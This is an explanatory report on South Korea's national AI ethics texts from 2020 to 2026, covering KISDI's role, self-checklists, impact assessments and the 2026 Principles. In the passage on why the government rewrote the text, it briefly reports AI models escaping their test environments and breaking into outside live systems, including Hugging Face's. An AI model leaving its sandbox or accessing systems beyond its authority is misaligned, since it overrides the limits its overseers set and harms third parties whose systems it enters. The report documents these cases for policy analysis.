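# KISDI and South Korea's national AI ethics standards, self-checklists and social-impact research

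## KISDI and the 2020 AI Ethics Standards

The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) is a state-funded South Korean research institute that studies telecommunications, broadcasting and internet policy. In 2020 it worked with the Ministry of Science and ICT on a national statement of ethics for artificial intelligence. The government adopted the statement on 23 December 2020 as the "Human-centred AI Ethics Standards", translated in some English versions as the "National AI Ethics Guidelines". The Standards cover everyone who makes, sells or uses AI, and they carry no penalties. In August 2026 the government announced a successor text, which also has no legal force, according to experts in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026).

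### KISDI's place in government

KISDI opened in February 1985 as the Telecommunications Policy Research Center. The National Research Council, the public body that oversees South Korea's policy institutes, lists it with about two dozen others in fields such as labour, energy and education. The law governing these institutes guarantees them autonomous management and covers the approval of their budgets and business plans (Korea Legislation Research Institute, English edition, 2019). The Office for Government Policy Coordination, which answers to the prime minister, administers that law. KISDI is therefore not a department of the Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry"), but the state funds it and its job is to help the state make policy.

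KISDI also worked on AI principles with the Korea Communications Commission, then the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, about a year before the ministry's 2020 Standards. In November 2019 the two jointly announced seven "Principles for a User-centred Intelligent Information Society". Two months later, according to Kim's *A Dedicated Organization for User Protection Policy in the Intelligent Information Age*, the commission said it would set up an Intelligent Information Society Policy Center inside KISDI to work on protecting users of AI and similar technologies. The centre's director, Moon Jung-wook, later presented the ministry's Standards to the public.

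Both texts are soft law, meaning published norms that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty. A firm that ignores them may lose customers or goodwill, but no regulator can fine it for that alone. In April 2021, the Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab, the developer of the chatbot Iruda, under data-protection law rather than under the privacy requirement in the 2020 Standards, which carries no penalty.

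Voluntary principles can later become law, though. In 2018 the ministry and two partner bodies issued South Korea's first official AI-related ethics principles, called PACT for publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Their content is now in Article 62(1) of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation, as Park, Cho and Lim (2024) note in *A Tough Balancing Act*, their history of Korean AI governance. Lawyers seem to have considered that possibility in 2020. In a newsletter on the draft Standards, *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표* (2020), the law firm Shin & Kim acknowledged that compliance was voluntary but still advised companies to treat the principles as ones an AI business must observe.

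The other forerunner was the recommendation on AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019. A group of more than fifty experts, under a Korean chair, had drafted its five principles. The recommendation too relied on voluntary compliance. Park and colleagues think South Korea could be so active internationally without changing its domestic policy because hardly any of the international texts would have obliged it to regulate.

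### From strategy to adopted text

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of December 2019 made ethics standards a government task and left their content open. Work on the content began in April 2020, when the ministry put together a research group of specialists in AI and ethics. The ministry gave its account of what followed in the press release it issued on adoption, 과학기술정보통신부's *과기정통부, 사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020), to which it attached the full text. The group compared the main AI ethics principles from South Korea and abroad, tied the result to theories in moral philosophy, and wrote a draft around the phrase "AI for Humanity". Three months of consultation with academics, companies and civic groups came next. (Park and colleagues put the consultation at a year, which does not fit between April and December.)

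The ministry and KISDI consulted the public late in the process, releasing the draft on 27 November and scheduling a hearing for 7 December. Citizens had eighteen days to comment, until 15 December, according to Jo in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*. Eight days later, on 23 December, the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which then coordinated AI policy, took up the finished text at its plenary meeting.

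KISDI announced both the draft and the final version of the Standards jointly with the ministry, and the comments went to a KISDI email address. It also published research reports on establishing national policy for ethical AI in 2020 and on ethics policy for human-centred AI in 2021. In February 2021 the two bodies held a seminar at which Moon was to present the Standards and the tasks for the year ahead. The ministry's release credited the draft to the research group without naming its members, so it does not show which sentences KISDI's researchers wrote. The cover of the Standards has the formula "relevant ministries, jointly" instead of KISDI's name or the ministry's, which makes the text the government's own.

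Some wording changed between the November draft and the version adopted in December. According to Shin & Kim's summary of the draft, its principle on technology was that AI has a purpose and an instrumental value that depend on what its users intend. In the adopted version, AI is a tool necessary for human life, and the process of making and using it must also be ethical. If the law firm's summary is accurate, this is an improvement, because users may intend to do harm. "Human-centred" also replaced "National" in the title, which explains the two English names.

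### What the Standards contain

The standards are about four pages long. Their highest value is "Humanity" (*inganseong*, which also means humaneness or human character). According to the preamble, AI should be useful to people and should also preserve and cultivate human character. It should not harm mind or body, should help reduce social inequality, and should achieve its ends by ethical means.

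Three basic principles follow from this.

*Human dignity.* Human beings are living creatures with bodies and reason, and their value cannot be exchanged for that of a machine, including AI. People may develop and use AI only in ways that do not harm human life or physical and mental health, and it must be safe and robust.

*The common good of society.* Society pursues the well-being and happiness of as many people as possible. Developers and users of AI must ensure access for people who are easily left behind in an information society, and AI for the public interest should improve the welfare of humanity as a whole.

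*Technology fit for its purpose.* AI must fit its purpose as a tool for human life, and do so by ethical means. Under this principle, society should also encourage and promote AI development for human life and prosperity, which is an unusual provision in a list of moral limits.

The dignity principle resembles Immanuel Kant's view that persons have a worth beyond price. The common-good principle is closer to utilitarianism, in which the number of people who benefit matters. Philosophers have argued for two centuries about cases where these two views conflict, and the drafters included both principles without saying which takes priority.

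Ten requirements then turn the principles into duties across the whole life of an AI system.

| Requirement | What people who develop, provide or use AI should do |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect the rights that all people hold equally, including those in international human rights law; do not infringe rights and freedoms |
| Privacy | Protect personal privacy at every stage; strive to minimise misuse of personal information |
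| Respect for diversity | Reflect the diversity of users; minimise bias by sex, age, disability, region, race, religion or nationality; apply commercial AI fairly to all; strive for access for vulnerable groups and an even spread of benefits |
| No harm | Do not use AI in order to harm people directly or indirectly; strive to prepare responses to risks and bad outcomes |
| Publicness | Use AI for the public good and humanity's common interest as well as for private happiness; steer it towards positive social change; educate people widely about it |
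| Solidarity | Maintain solidarity between groups and consider future generations; give different parties a fair chance to take part; strive for international cooperation |
| Data management | Use data only for its intended purpose; manage quality and risk so as to minimise bias in the data |
| Accountability | Designate who is responsible, and so strive to limit damage; make clear how responsibility divides between developers, providers and users |
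| Safety | Strive to prevent potential risks; strive to include a function with which users can control the system when it clearly errs or violates rights |
| Transparency | Strive for the level of transparency and explainability that suits the situation; tell people in advance that a product uses AI and what its risks are |

Eight of the 22 clauses under these headings require only effort, using a Korean verb ending that means "must strive to". The outright duties include respecting human rights, using data only for its intended purpose and giving notice of AI use. Safety is the only requirement in which every clause uses the weaker wording. Shin & Kim presented the safety duties in the November draft as outright obligations, but they shortened other clauses in the same way, so the wording may not have been softened in December.

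### Why the government made it voluntary

In its press release, the ministry described the Standards as a moral and self-regulatory norm rather than a binding law or directive. It said it chose this approach to respect companies' autonomy, encourage the technology, and remain flexible as technology and society change. According to the preamble, the drafters did not want to restrict AI research or industrial growth, or to place unfair burdens on firms seeking legitimate profit. They also wanted a general text that people in particular fields could use to develop their own detailed norms, and that the government could keep amending as a "platform" for debate.

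The flexibility argument has some force, because a detailed statute written in 2020 would have described AI as it was before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public. The growth argument concerns what firms would like and has no bearing on whether voluntary norms protect anyone, but the ministry kept returning to it. Koo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds AI Ethics Policy Seminar* reported that before the February 2021 seminar, with the Iruda controversy in the news, officials said they wanted to keep ethics issues from hindering a technology and industry still in their growth stage.

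The government also planned changes to the law. On 24 December 2020, the day after the Standards were adopted, ministers had on their agenda a separate plan with 30 tasks for revising AI laws and regulations, the *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020). It is attributed to 관계부처 합동 ("relevant ministries, jointly"), the same name that appears on the cover of the Standards. In the plan, officials cited forecasts that AI would add 13 to 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030. They also cited the gender bias in Amazon's experimental hiring system as a reason to prepare for unfair algorithms. Ethics and legislation therefore proceeded separately, and citizens had to look to legislation for enforceable rules.

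### No fixed order among the principles

The drafters acknowledged in the preamble that their principles and requirements can conflict, but declined to rank them. They wrote that how to settle a conflict depends on the context, and recommended that everyone affected, directly or indirectly, take part in continuing discussion to find a compromise.

Suppose, for example, that a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan and she asks why. Under the principle of transparency, she should get a full answer, but the system learned from the records of earlier borrowers, who have a right to privacy.

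Often there is no real conflict. The bank can tell her that it would have approved the loan if her card debt had been four million won lower, which reveals nothing about anybody else. Problems arise when the bank compares her with other borrowers. Suppose it explains that four people from her small company borrowed before her and three defaulted. She probably knows all four, and if the one who repaid hears of it, he will know that the other three did not. The same default rate among 4,000 borrowers would reveal almost nothing about any one of them.

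If she suspects that the system gives lower scores to people from her home region, one of the grounds of bias in the diversity requirement, her own file isn't enough to show whether she is right. Somebody has to compare refusals across many applicants with similar finances, but those applicants provided their data to get a loan, not to take part in a bias study. Read strictly, the data-management requirement prevents the check that the diversity requirement seems to need. A sensible solution is for the bank or an auditor to run the comparison internally and publish refusal rates only for large groups.

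A fixed ranking would have handled these cases badly. If privacy always came first, the bank could withhold even the harmless figure for 4,000 people, and if transparency always came first, it would have to release the figure for four. The right choice depends on the size of the group, which no ranking of abstract principles takes into account, so the drafters were right not to rank them.

The weakness is that, in practice, the bank settles the conflict alone. Nobody has a duty to convene the discussion that the drafters recommended, and the earlier borrowers will never hear that their interests are at stake. A bank that sends a one-line refusal citing other customers' privacy can claim to have followed the Standards about as plausibly as one that ran the regional comparison. The transparency requirement even provides the excuse, since it requires openness only after weighing conflicts with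 other principles.

### Strong AI and species-centrism

In a short appendix, the drafters wrote that the Standards do not presuppose "strong AI" or treat AI as an independent person. They defined strong AI as AI that is sentient, self-aware, and able to actually think and act.

This definition concerns minds rather than capability. A system could outperform people at most tasks and still, for all anyone knows, feel nothing, and the ten requirements would apply to it like any other. The drafters set aside the question of whether an AI might have rights or responsibilities of its own. This fits the accountability requirement, which divides responsibility among developers, providers and users and assigns none to the AI itself.

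In a second disclaimer in the appendix, the drafters wrote that "AI for Humanity" means that AI is a means for human beings, but that they did not wish to advocate "human species-centrism" or human selfishness. The disclaimer adds no duty, and the drafters did not explain who else should count. None of the ten requirements mentions animals or the natural environment. The clause on future generations comes closest to widening the scope of concern, but it also covers only humans.

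### What scholars and civic groups made of it

Park and colleagues found the principles and requirements "relatively conventional", since they largely followed guidance already published around the world. Hwang and Park (2020), in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, had counted more than a hundred AI ethics charters worldwide by that April, including seven in South Korea, going back to a draft robot charter of 2007. Park and colleagues thought the 2020 Standards differed in how openly the government included the growth of the industry in a text about trustworthy AI. They called this approach "promote-first, regulate-later" and saw it throughout Korean AI policy. The wording of the Standards supports their reading, particularly the call to promote AI within the principle on technology.

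Hwang and Park finished their study months before the Standards existed, but it offers a useful test for them. They checked the seven earlier Korean charters against seven threats from AI and found two weak spots. The charters did not properly address AI taking people's jobs. Their provisions on lethal autonomous weapons were suitable, but Hwang and Park expected these to be hard to put into practice while military powers were competing to build such weapons.

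The 2020 Standards are not much better on employment or weapons. None of the ten requirements mentions employment, even though the roadmap officials took up a day later included a forecast that some seven million jobs would change by 2030. Read literally, the no-harm requirement forbids any use of AI that aims to hurt people, which would include armed autonomous systems. The drafters did not mention the military, and Hwang and Park note that South Korea had unveiled an unmanned sentry system for its northern border in 2007.

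In November 2020, the same month as the government's draft, the Consumers Union of Korea published eight principles for consumer rights in the age of AI. Most of them, including fairness, safety, transparency and accountability, have counterparts in the government's text, but the last, relief for damage, does not. The government asked developers and providers to limit harm and settle who is responsible for it, but none of its ten requirements called for compensating the person harmed. In May 2021, five months after the standards were adopted, 120 civic groups called on the government and the National Assembly for laws to protect human rights, safety and democracy from AI.

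It is less clear whether the voluntary Standards changed what companies did. The OECD's catalogue entry for them, *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, last updated in September 2022, lists "No" under "Evaluated". Participants in the 2020 consultations had already asked for practical help, and the ministry promised them checklists for developers, suppliers and users.

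## Self-checklists for developers and research on AI's social impact

The checklists became a formal task on 13 May 2021, when the ministries, again under the joint name 관계부처 합동, issued a strategy for trustworthy AI. The checklists were part of KISDI's job of working out how people could put the 2020 Standards into practice. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which writes technical standards, took on a method for verifying AI systems and a voluntary certificate. The ministries also planned to spend 65 billion won between 2022 and 2026 on research into explainable and fair AI.

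Two figures in the strategy help explain the effort. In 2020 the consultancy Oxford Insights ranked South Korea 7th of 194 countries for its government's readiness to use AI, but only 21st of 34 for using it responsibly. That December, a young people's network in Seoul surveyed 456 citizens, and only 55 said they could leave an important personal decision to AI.

### Turning a requirement into a question

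The ministries included four sample questions in the strategy and matched each to the ten requirements of the 2020 Standards.

| Sample question, in paraphrase | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Did you use personal information to train or develop the system? | Privacy; data management |
| Did you consider how preferences vary in society, and how users differ in what they can cope with? | Respect for diversity; publicness |
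| Can an auditor trace how you developed the system, for example from records of where the training data came from? | Accountability; transparency |
| Can you explain the system's results to users? | Transparency |

The 2020 Standards only call for developers to strive for explainability, which almost any team can claim to do. The last question is whether the team can explain a result, which someone can test by picking twenty outputs and trying to explain them to a person outside the team. The question about diversity is much weaker, because a team that discussed the subject for five minutes can truthfully answer yes. The question about personal information has no right answer, and a yes only means that the team must then consider consent and purpose.

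The checklist for developers and researchers was planned for 2021, and the one for providers and users for 2022. The Asia Business Daily's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability* reported that KISDI's Moon Aram presented the checklist at a public seminar in November 2021. The ministry and KISDI issued a draft version in 2022, and by May 2023 were offering it to people who plan and operate AI services.

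A company that answers no to a question faces no outside consequences. The ministries planned an online tool that would suggest improvements based on other cases, and a handbook explaining the questions through real incidents. They also considered making the checklist part of the voluntary certificate and giving certified products preference in public purchasing. A team has little reason to answer falsely in private, but if its answers helped the company win government contracts, someone outside the company would have to check them.

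The evidence that companies use the checklist comes from trials. At a ministry meeting in May 2023, companies described applying it to chatbots, writing tools and video, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics*. Trials presented at the ministry's own event are poor evidence of what an ordinary company does, though, and a completed checklist doesn't show that anyone changed a product because of it. Companies don't file their answers, so the ministry would have to survey them, or inspect some, to find out.

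### What a checklist could have caught in Iruda

The start-up Scatter Lab released the chatbot Iruda in December 2020 and suspended it about a month later. The 2021 strategy lists three problems: possible privacy violations in how the company assembled and used its training data, bias in the data and algorithm, and users who sexually harassed the chatbot. The bias appeared as hateful remarks about sexual minorities. APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights organisations, list Iruda's hate speech and privacy violations first among their concerns about AI in South Korea.

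The privacy problem falls under the privacy and data-management requirements. A checklist was most likely to catch this problem because the company knows where its data came from before training. The sample question about personal information would have raised the subject but not settled whether the use was lawful.

The hateful remarks touch the requirements on human rights, diversity and harm. A self-check on paper helps much less with such remarks. Developers can consider diversity in good faith and still release a model that insults people, because the insults depend on what the model learned and on what a user types. The diversity requirement also omits sexual orientation from its named grounds of bias, so a team working down that list could have skipped the group that Iruda insulted. To find the problem, somebody had to talk to the chatbot at length about many groups of people, count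 the bad replies and decide how many were too many for a launch.

The harassment is harder to classify under the 2020 Standards, which did not treat AI as a person and so gave Iruda no rights for users to violate. The nearest fit is the safety requirement, which covers potential risks. It would have been worth asking a company about foreseeable misuse before it released a chatbot to the public. A checklist for users would not have helped, since people intent on harassing a chatbot are unlikely to complete one.

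The ministries drew a different lesson from the case, arguing that small companies lack the staff and money to write ethics principles and keep to them, and citing Iruda's maker as the example. But the same note recorded that the company had raised five billion won from SoftBank and that its chief executive had appeared on a Forbes list of young leaders. A company in that position could have spent an afternoon on a list of questions. A start-up may skip expensive testing for lack of money, but it can still ask where its data came from.

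Officials also seem to have underrated the risks of chatbots. A sample table in the strategy compared the safety checks needed for a chatbot and a self-driving car. The chatbot was in the low-risk group and needed only one check out of five, keeping abnormal data out of training. The car needed all five, including one on avoiding danger in unforeseen situations. This makes sense for physical safety, but it doesn't fit what had gone wrong four months earlier, when the chatbot Iruda got into trouble in conversations its maker was unprepared for.

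Scatter Lab then drafted its own chatbot checklist, which it intended to follow voluntarily. Cha, in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*, reported that the company presented the draft at the AI Ethics Policy Forum on 8 June 2022, along with the main improvements in Iruda 2.0, then in a pilot. The ministry had launched the forum that February for companies, academics and officials to discuss how to develop and use AI ethically, and held this second meeting with KISDI and TTA. Scatter Lab knew better than anyone where its first product had failed, so it made sense for the company to draft the questions. But it could also leave out any that the new version would fail, so outsiders needed a say in the final list.

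Another meeting that August included a second company draft, for an AI writing tool. Alchera, which makes software that spots wildfires in video, presented the results of a technical reliability test. The Asia Business Daily's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* also reported that the ministry planned to publish candidate checklists by sector. Wildfire detection is easier to test than conversation because a picture either shows a fire or doesn't, but hateful replies can also be counted once people agree on which replies are hateful.

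The industry also took up the chatbot work. In September 2023 the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO) published an ethics guideline for chatbots, which KISO (2023) described as the first from a private body. Naver, Kakao and Scatter Lab sat on KISO's committee for new technology. Members apply the guideline voluntarily and can base their own service policies on it.

### Other checklists and technical requirements

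Several other public bodies issued lists that are easy to confuse with KISDI's.

| Issuer and date | Who uses it | Form | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry and KISDI, draft issued in 2022 | Developers; later also planners and operators | Questions based on the ten requirements | The company decides what to do |
| Personal Information Protection Commission, 31 May 2021 | Developers and operators who handle personal data | 16 items with 54 checks | Breaking a legal duty can bring a penalty |
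| Industry ministry's standards agency, 14 June 2023 | Developers, providers and users | Ethical issues to consider and review | The list is for reference |
| TTA, 6 December 2023 | Organisations involved in an AI system | 15 technical requirements | The system does not meet the standard |

The Personal Information Protection Commission's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist* (2021) is the strictest of these lists for the person filling it in. Users answer yes, no or not applicable to each item, which the commission marks as a legal duty or a recommendation. The items cover planning, data collection, use and destruction. Some are duties for only one kind of organisation. A public body must assess the privacy impact of a system that holds, for example, sensitive or identifying data on 50,000 people, while the commission only recommends an assessment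 for private companies.

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on private messages that people gave it for another service. Under the commission's flowchart, it first has to decide whether the new use falls within the purpose for which it collected the messages. If it doesn't, the company can't use them without separate consent or some other legal ground. KISDI's sample question only brings the team to the start of this sequence. The commission published its checklist a month after fining Scatter Lab, too late for the first Iruda, but a developer who worked through it honestly would find it hard to miss that kind of problem.

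The industry ministry's list came from the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards. It covers transparency, fairness, privacy, convenience and sustainability. It was the first national standard on AI ethics. Lee Kyung-min's *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist* describes it as the country's first checklist, but the privacy regulator's was two years older.

TTA's requirements are closer to engineering. They include removing bias from the training data and the model, preparing defences against attacks, and building a safe mode with a procedure for reporting faults. According to Shin & Kim's *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023), all fifteen are "mandatory" because the drafters had in mind the high-risk uses named in a bill then before the National Assembly. A company had to meet all fifteen to conform to the standard, but it could legally ignore the standard because an association had issued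 it.

The standard grew out of the 2020 Standards and a series of development guidebooks by the ministry and TTA. TTA's *2022 Trustworthy AI Development Guidebook* (2022) gave developers and planners items to check for themselves. Later editions covered medicine, self-driving cars and public services, then hiring, policing and generative AI. The hiring edition, 과학기술정보통신부·한국정보통신기술협회's *2024 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서* (2024), makes clear that companies could pick whatever suited them. A recruiter could therefore skip the items on bias and still say that it had used the guidebook, which is harder to do under the standard.

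Self-checks are now also used alongside binding law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives operators of "high-impact" AI duties on risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight and record-keeping. A guideline for those operators includes self-check items in an appendix, after the forms for the safety records they must keep. This follows the privacy regulator's approach rather than KISDI's original one, in that companies still check themselves but some of the items are backed by law.

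### A survey and the Digital Bill of Rights

KISDI also studied how digital technology as a whole might affect society, beyond the individual systems that checklists cover. It began this project on "megatrends" in 2021 with academic societies in fields from engineering to sociology. The researchers sorted possible futures by whether society pursues innovation or stability, and by whether many people share the benefits or a few keep them. This gave four scenarios, and the researchers then surveyed the public and experts on which they wanted.

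Of the public respondents, 62.3 per cent chose a "digital shared prosperity society", with fast innovation and redistribution, and 27.4 per cent chose a "safety-oriented" society that also shares the benefits but changes more slowly. Officials reported these figures in the government's guide to the Digital Bill of Rights, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2023), and concluded that people value both growth through innovation and fair sharing of its gains.

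The options made the second half of that conclusion almost inevitable, because the two remaining scenarios were a winner-takes-all society with severe polarisation and a stagnant one run for vested interests, and few people would pick either. The choice between the two attractive futures is more informative, but it was also lopsided. The survey described the safety-first future as having low economic dynamism, so people who thought safer technology would also be good for growth had no option that matched their view. The survey is therefore weak evidence that Koreans would trade safety for speed in any particular use of AI.

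On 25 September 2023 the government announced the Digital Bill of Rights, a 28-article charter whose stated goal is a shared prosperity society. KISDI had worked on the charter's basic direction with two other state institutes, and the AI Ethics Policy Forum, which by then had about thirty experts, had discussed its contents. One article covers the ethical development and use of technology. The charter gave ministries a direction for later laws, and the guide left specific legal changes to further research and debate.

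### Assessing the impact of AI services

The 2021 strategy also included impact assessments, which examine how a service affects the people around it. These already had a legal basis in Article 56 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation, which allows but does not require the government to assess the effects of widely used intelligent services on society, the economy and daily life. Canada, which the ministries cited as a model, requires federal departments to complete an assessment before they put an automated decision system into service, and to publish the result.

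The ministries suggested sorting harms into four grades by how long they last and whether people can recover from them, with stricter transparency and monitoring requirements for the higher grades. They wanted to start with public services such as traffic systems and automated administration. The scale makes sense for these two, since a badly timed traffic light delays drivers by a few minutes and an engineer can reset it the same day, while a family wrongly refused a benefit may fall behind on the rent for months.

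Trials of social impact assessment for AI services began in 2023 at the National Information Society Agency, a state body separate from KISDI. The agency tested the assessment on services in health care and finance, using questionnaires and in-depth interviews with providers and experts. It did not question patients or borrowers, who would have known most about being subject to these services, but it planned to include ordinary citizens in 2024, when it would turn to education and transport. This account comes from Lee Sang-wook's 2024 paper for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO. The paper compares South Korean practice with the two assessments that UNESCO designed to support its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

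KISDI's own contribution is a framework for ethical impact assessment, which it developed for the ministry. It published a draft in November 2023 and a final version in 2024. The government carries out the assessment, on a type of product or service, in four steps:

1. Choose the service to assess.
2. Gather basic facts about it.
3. Judge its good and bad effects, including its effects on each of the ten requirements, and look for ways to increase the good and reduce the bad.
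4. Write a report with policy recommendations.

KISDI planned to try the framework on a selected AI service during 2024. The framework fixes one weakness of the checklists, because the company no longer judges itself. It could also reveal problems that no single company sees. For example, if users harass every companion chatbot on the market, each maker may think only its own customers do it, while an assessor looking at all the chatbots would notice the pattern. But the process ends in advice, which companies can ignore.

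UNESCO's ethical impact assessment also examines one AI system at a time, and officials can use it before or after release. UNESCO's other tool, the readiness assessment, is for whole countries. It has five general questions, including whether the government tells citizens when it uses automated decisions about them, followed by 30 indicators covering law, society, science and education, the economy and infrastructure. By the summer of 2024, Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal had completed it, and about fifty other countries were still working on it.

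South Korea was not among them, and Lee Sang-wook, a philosopher at Hanyang University, saw no pressing reason for it to join. He thought it already had its own standards, checklists and certification, and was by any measure a fairly exemplary follower of the UNESCO recommendation. He said leading AI countries stay away because they may find the exercise a nuisance, since its conclusions could conflict with their own strategies.

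That may lead governments to avoid the assessment, but it is why citizens should want one, since a review that can only agree with existing policy isn't worth much. Lee partly concedes this later in the paper, where he suggests using UNESCO's readiness questions, and similar ones from the World Bank, to find out what South Korea still lacks. His favourable verdict also rests mostly on the tools the country had built rather than on the results of using them. He thanks two experts, including the KISDI researcher Moon Aram, for comments that improved his draft.

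Lee advised against scoring companies in KISDI's planned trial. He wanted the assessors to help companies cope with tightening rules abroad by pointing out gaps and suggesting how to close them. This is sensible for a first trial, because a company that expects a bad score will show the assessors as little as it can. But it suits the companies better than their customers. Someone choosing a chatbot for a lonely parent would like to know which ones did badly, and won't find out if the assessors advise the makers privately.

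## The 2026 AI Ethics Principles

The ministry and KISDI began replacing the 2020 Standards in December 2025, a month before the AI Basic Act came into force. The new text, the "Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles", is dated 21 August 2026 and has the same collective author as the 2020 Standards, 관계부처 합동 (the relevant ministries jointly). It is 23 pages long, compared with about four for the 2020 Standards, and most of the extra pages are tables showing who should do what.

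### Why the government rewrote the text

Article 27 of the AI Basic Act provides for national AI ethics principles, and the drafters cite it as the basis for the 2026 text. The 2020 Standards had no such statutory basis. The new text still has no legal force, and the drafters wrote that it does not replace any law. Formally, ministries and industries are meant to build their own guidelines on it.

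DigitalToday, a Korean news outlet, reported concerns that the relationships among guidelines from different ministries, agencies and sectors were unclear and could cause confusion. The Interior Ministry had added six principles for the public sector in November 2025, according to Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025). An official buying a chatbot for a city government that winter could consult those six principles, the ten requirements of 2020 and the privacy regulator's 54 checks, but would have had to work out alone how they fitted together. The 2026 Principles solve only part of this problem, because the drafters did not withdraw any older guideline or explain what happens when one differs from the new Principles.

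AI had also changed. Choi Woo-seok, who heads the ministry's AI safety and trust support division, said the drafters treated AI as essential infrastructure whose use is no longer optional (Money Today, *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*, 2026). Officials were thinking of everyday disputes over plagiarism, workplace surveillance and AI in hiring, and of AI systems that had escaped their test environments.

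A footnote to the government's reasons for the Principles mentions a developer's disclosure that its AI models had gone beyond their intended scope during a performance evaluation and accessed outside systems. The footnote does not name the developer, but the government's slides describe two cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a 2026 post on the developers' forum PyTorchKR that reproduces them. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other models found an unknown flaw in the test infrastructure, left their isolated environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and other models entered outside organisations' systems because a configuration error had led them to treat real systems as simulated targets. The footnote most likely refers to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI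 disclosed on 21 July, but its wording would also fit Anthropic's cases.

### From the first draft to approval

A nine-member advisory committee discussed the direction of the new text, and an eight-member working group drafted it. The ministry held the panel's launch ceremony on 13 March 2026. According to DigitalToday, it then planned to finish a draft by mid-April and a final text by June, but it missed both dates.

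The first draft came out on 28 May. Its three values were human dignity, the common good of society and the trustworthiness of technology. Its six principles were human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety, and transparency. The public could comment until 8 July, about six weeks, compared with eighteen days in 2020. The second vice minister hoped the result would become a "global benchmark", according to Asia Business Daily's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled*.

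Accountability was missing from the list, although it had been one of the ten requirements in 2020. *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* (최, 2026) reports that the ministry made it a separate principle in the second draft after receiving 116 written comments. This is the clearest sign that the consultation made a difference. The drafters also moved sustainability up to the values, where it replaced the trustworthiness of technology, and added reliability as a principle. The break-ins became public between the two drafts, too late to have prompted the rewrite, but they may explain why reliability, which now includes a clause on keeping AI within its permitted authority, became a separate principle.

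The ministry and KISDI presented the second draft at a public debate in Seoul on 14 August. The speakers had only a week to influence the final text, which is dated 21 August and has the same values and principles. Ministers responsible for science and technology approved it at a meeting held in writing, and the ministry announced it on 24 August. The ministry had collected 153 opinions in all, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles*.

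### Values, principles and roles

The three final values are human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. Seven principles put them into practice.

| Principle | What people and organisations involved with AI should do |
|---|---|
| Human-centredness | Use AI to support human judgement; define its role and strive to let people intervene; guard against over-reliance |
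| Privacy protection | Do not use AI for unjust surveillance; process personal data only for set purposes; respect people's control over their data |
| Fairness and inclusiveness | Strive to prevent bias, to give everyone access and to secure everyone's right to take part in discussions about AI |
| Accountability | Know one's own role; establish who is responsible when something goes wrong and see that victims get redress; accept more responsibility if one has more influence |
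| Safety | Prevent harm to life, health and property; match safeguards to the level of risk; prepare for risks to society |
| Reliability | Set a minimum level of performance and keep to it; strive to keep AI within its purpose and authority; monitor it in use |
| Transparency | Tell people that AI is in use, how far, and with what limits; strive to share its criteria and risk level |

The seven principles contain twenty clauses, and each clause has a table of roles for suppliers, users, and government and society. Suppliers include anyone who plans, develops, provides or operates a system. According to the PyTorchKR post, the tables contain 126 items: 41 for suppliers, 36 for users and 49 for government and society. The last group includes journalists, academics and civic groups as well as ministries.

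The principles also define "affected persons" as people whose safety, rights or opportunities are affected by an AI system, whether or not they use it, such as someone refused a loan by a bank on the advice of an AI system. The tables have no column for affected persons because the drafters gave them claims on others instead of tasks. Under the transparency tables, the bank should let the loan applicant understand the criteria and main grounds for the decision, and give her a way to ask for an explanation or to check the information she would need to contest it.

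The drafters included a disclaimer that the explanatory part, which contains every role item in the tables, should not be read as widening the principles or adding duties. A company can therefore ignore an item and still claim to respect the clause above it.

### What changed from the 2020 text

| 2020 Standards | 2026 Principles |
|---|---|
| Humanity, the highest value | No single highest value |
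| Human dignity | Kept as a value, with more weight on people's own choices |
| Common good of society | Kept as a value; members of society decide together what it requires |
| Technology fit for its purpose | Dropped as a basic principle; reliability covers a narrower version |
| Human rights | Merged into human dignity |
| Privacy | Kept and extended to surveillance and control over one's data |
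| Respect for diversity | Became fairness and inclusiveness |
| No harm | Merged into safety |
| Publicness | Merged into the common good |
| Solidarity | Split between sustainability, fairness and the preamble |
| Data management | Split, mainly between privacy and fairness |
| Accountability | Kept; redress and greater responsibility for the powerful are new |
| Safety | Kept; risks to society as a whole are new |
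| Transparency | Kept |
| No equivalent | Over-reliance on AI; minimum performance |

The drafters again chose not to rank the principles, leaving those involved to resolve conflicts between principles through discussion. They dropped the 2020 appendix on strong AI and species-centrism.

Some of the mergers lost content. The 2020 rule about using data only for its intended purpose covered all data, but it now covers only personal information. The explanatory notes on bias give sex, age, disability, race and social status as examples. The list no longer includes region, religion or nationality, and it still omits sexual orientation. But suppliers should now check whether a system's results encourage hatred or prejudice, which addresses much more directly what went wrong with the chatbot Iruda.

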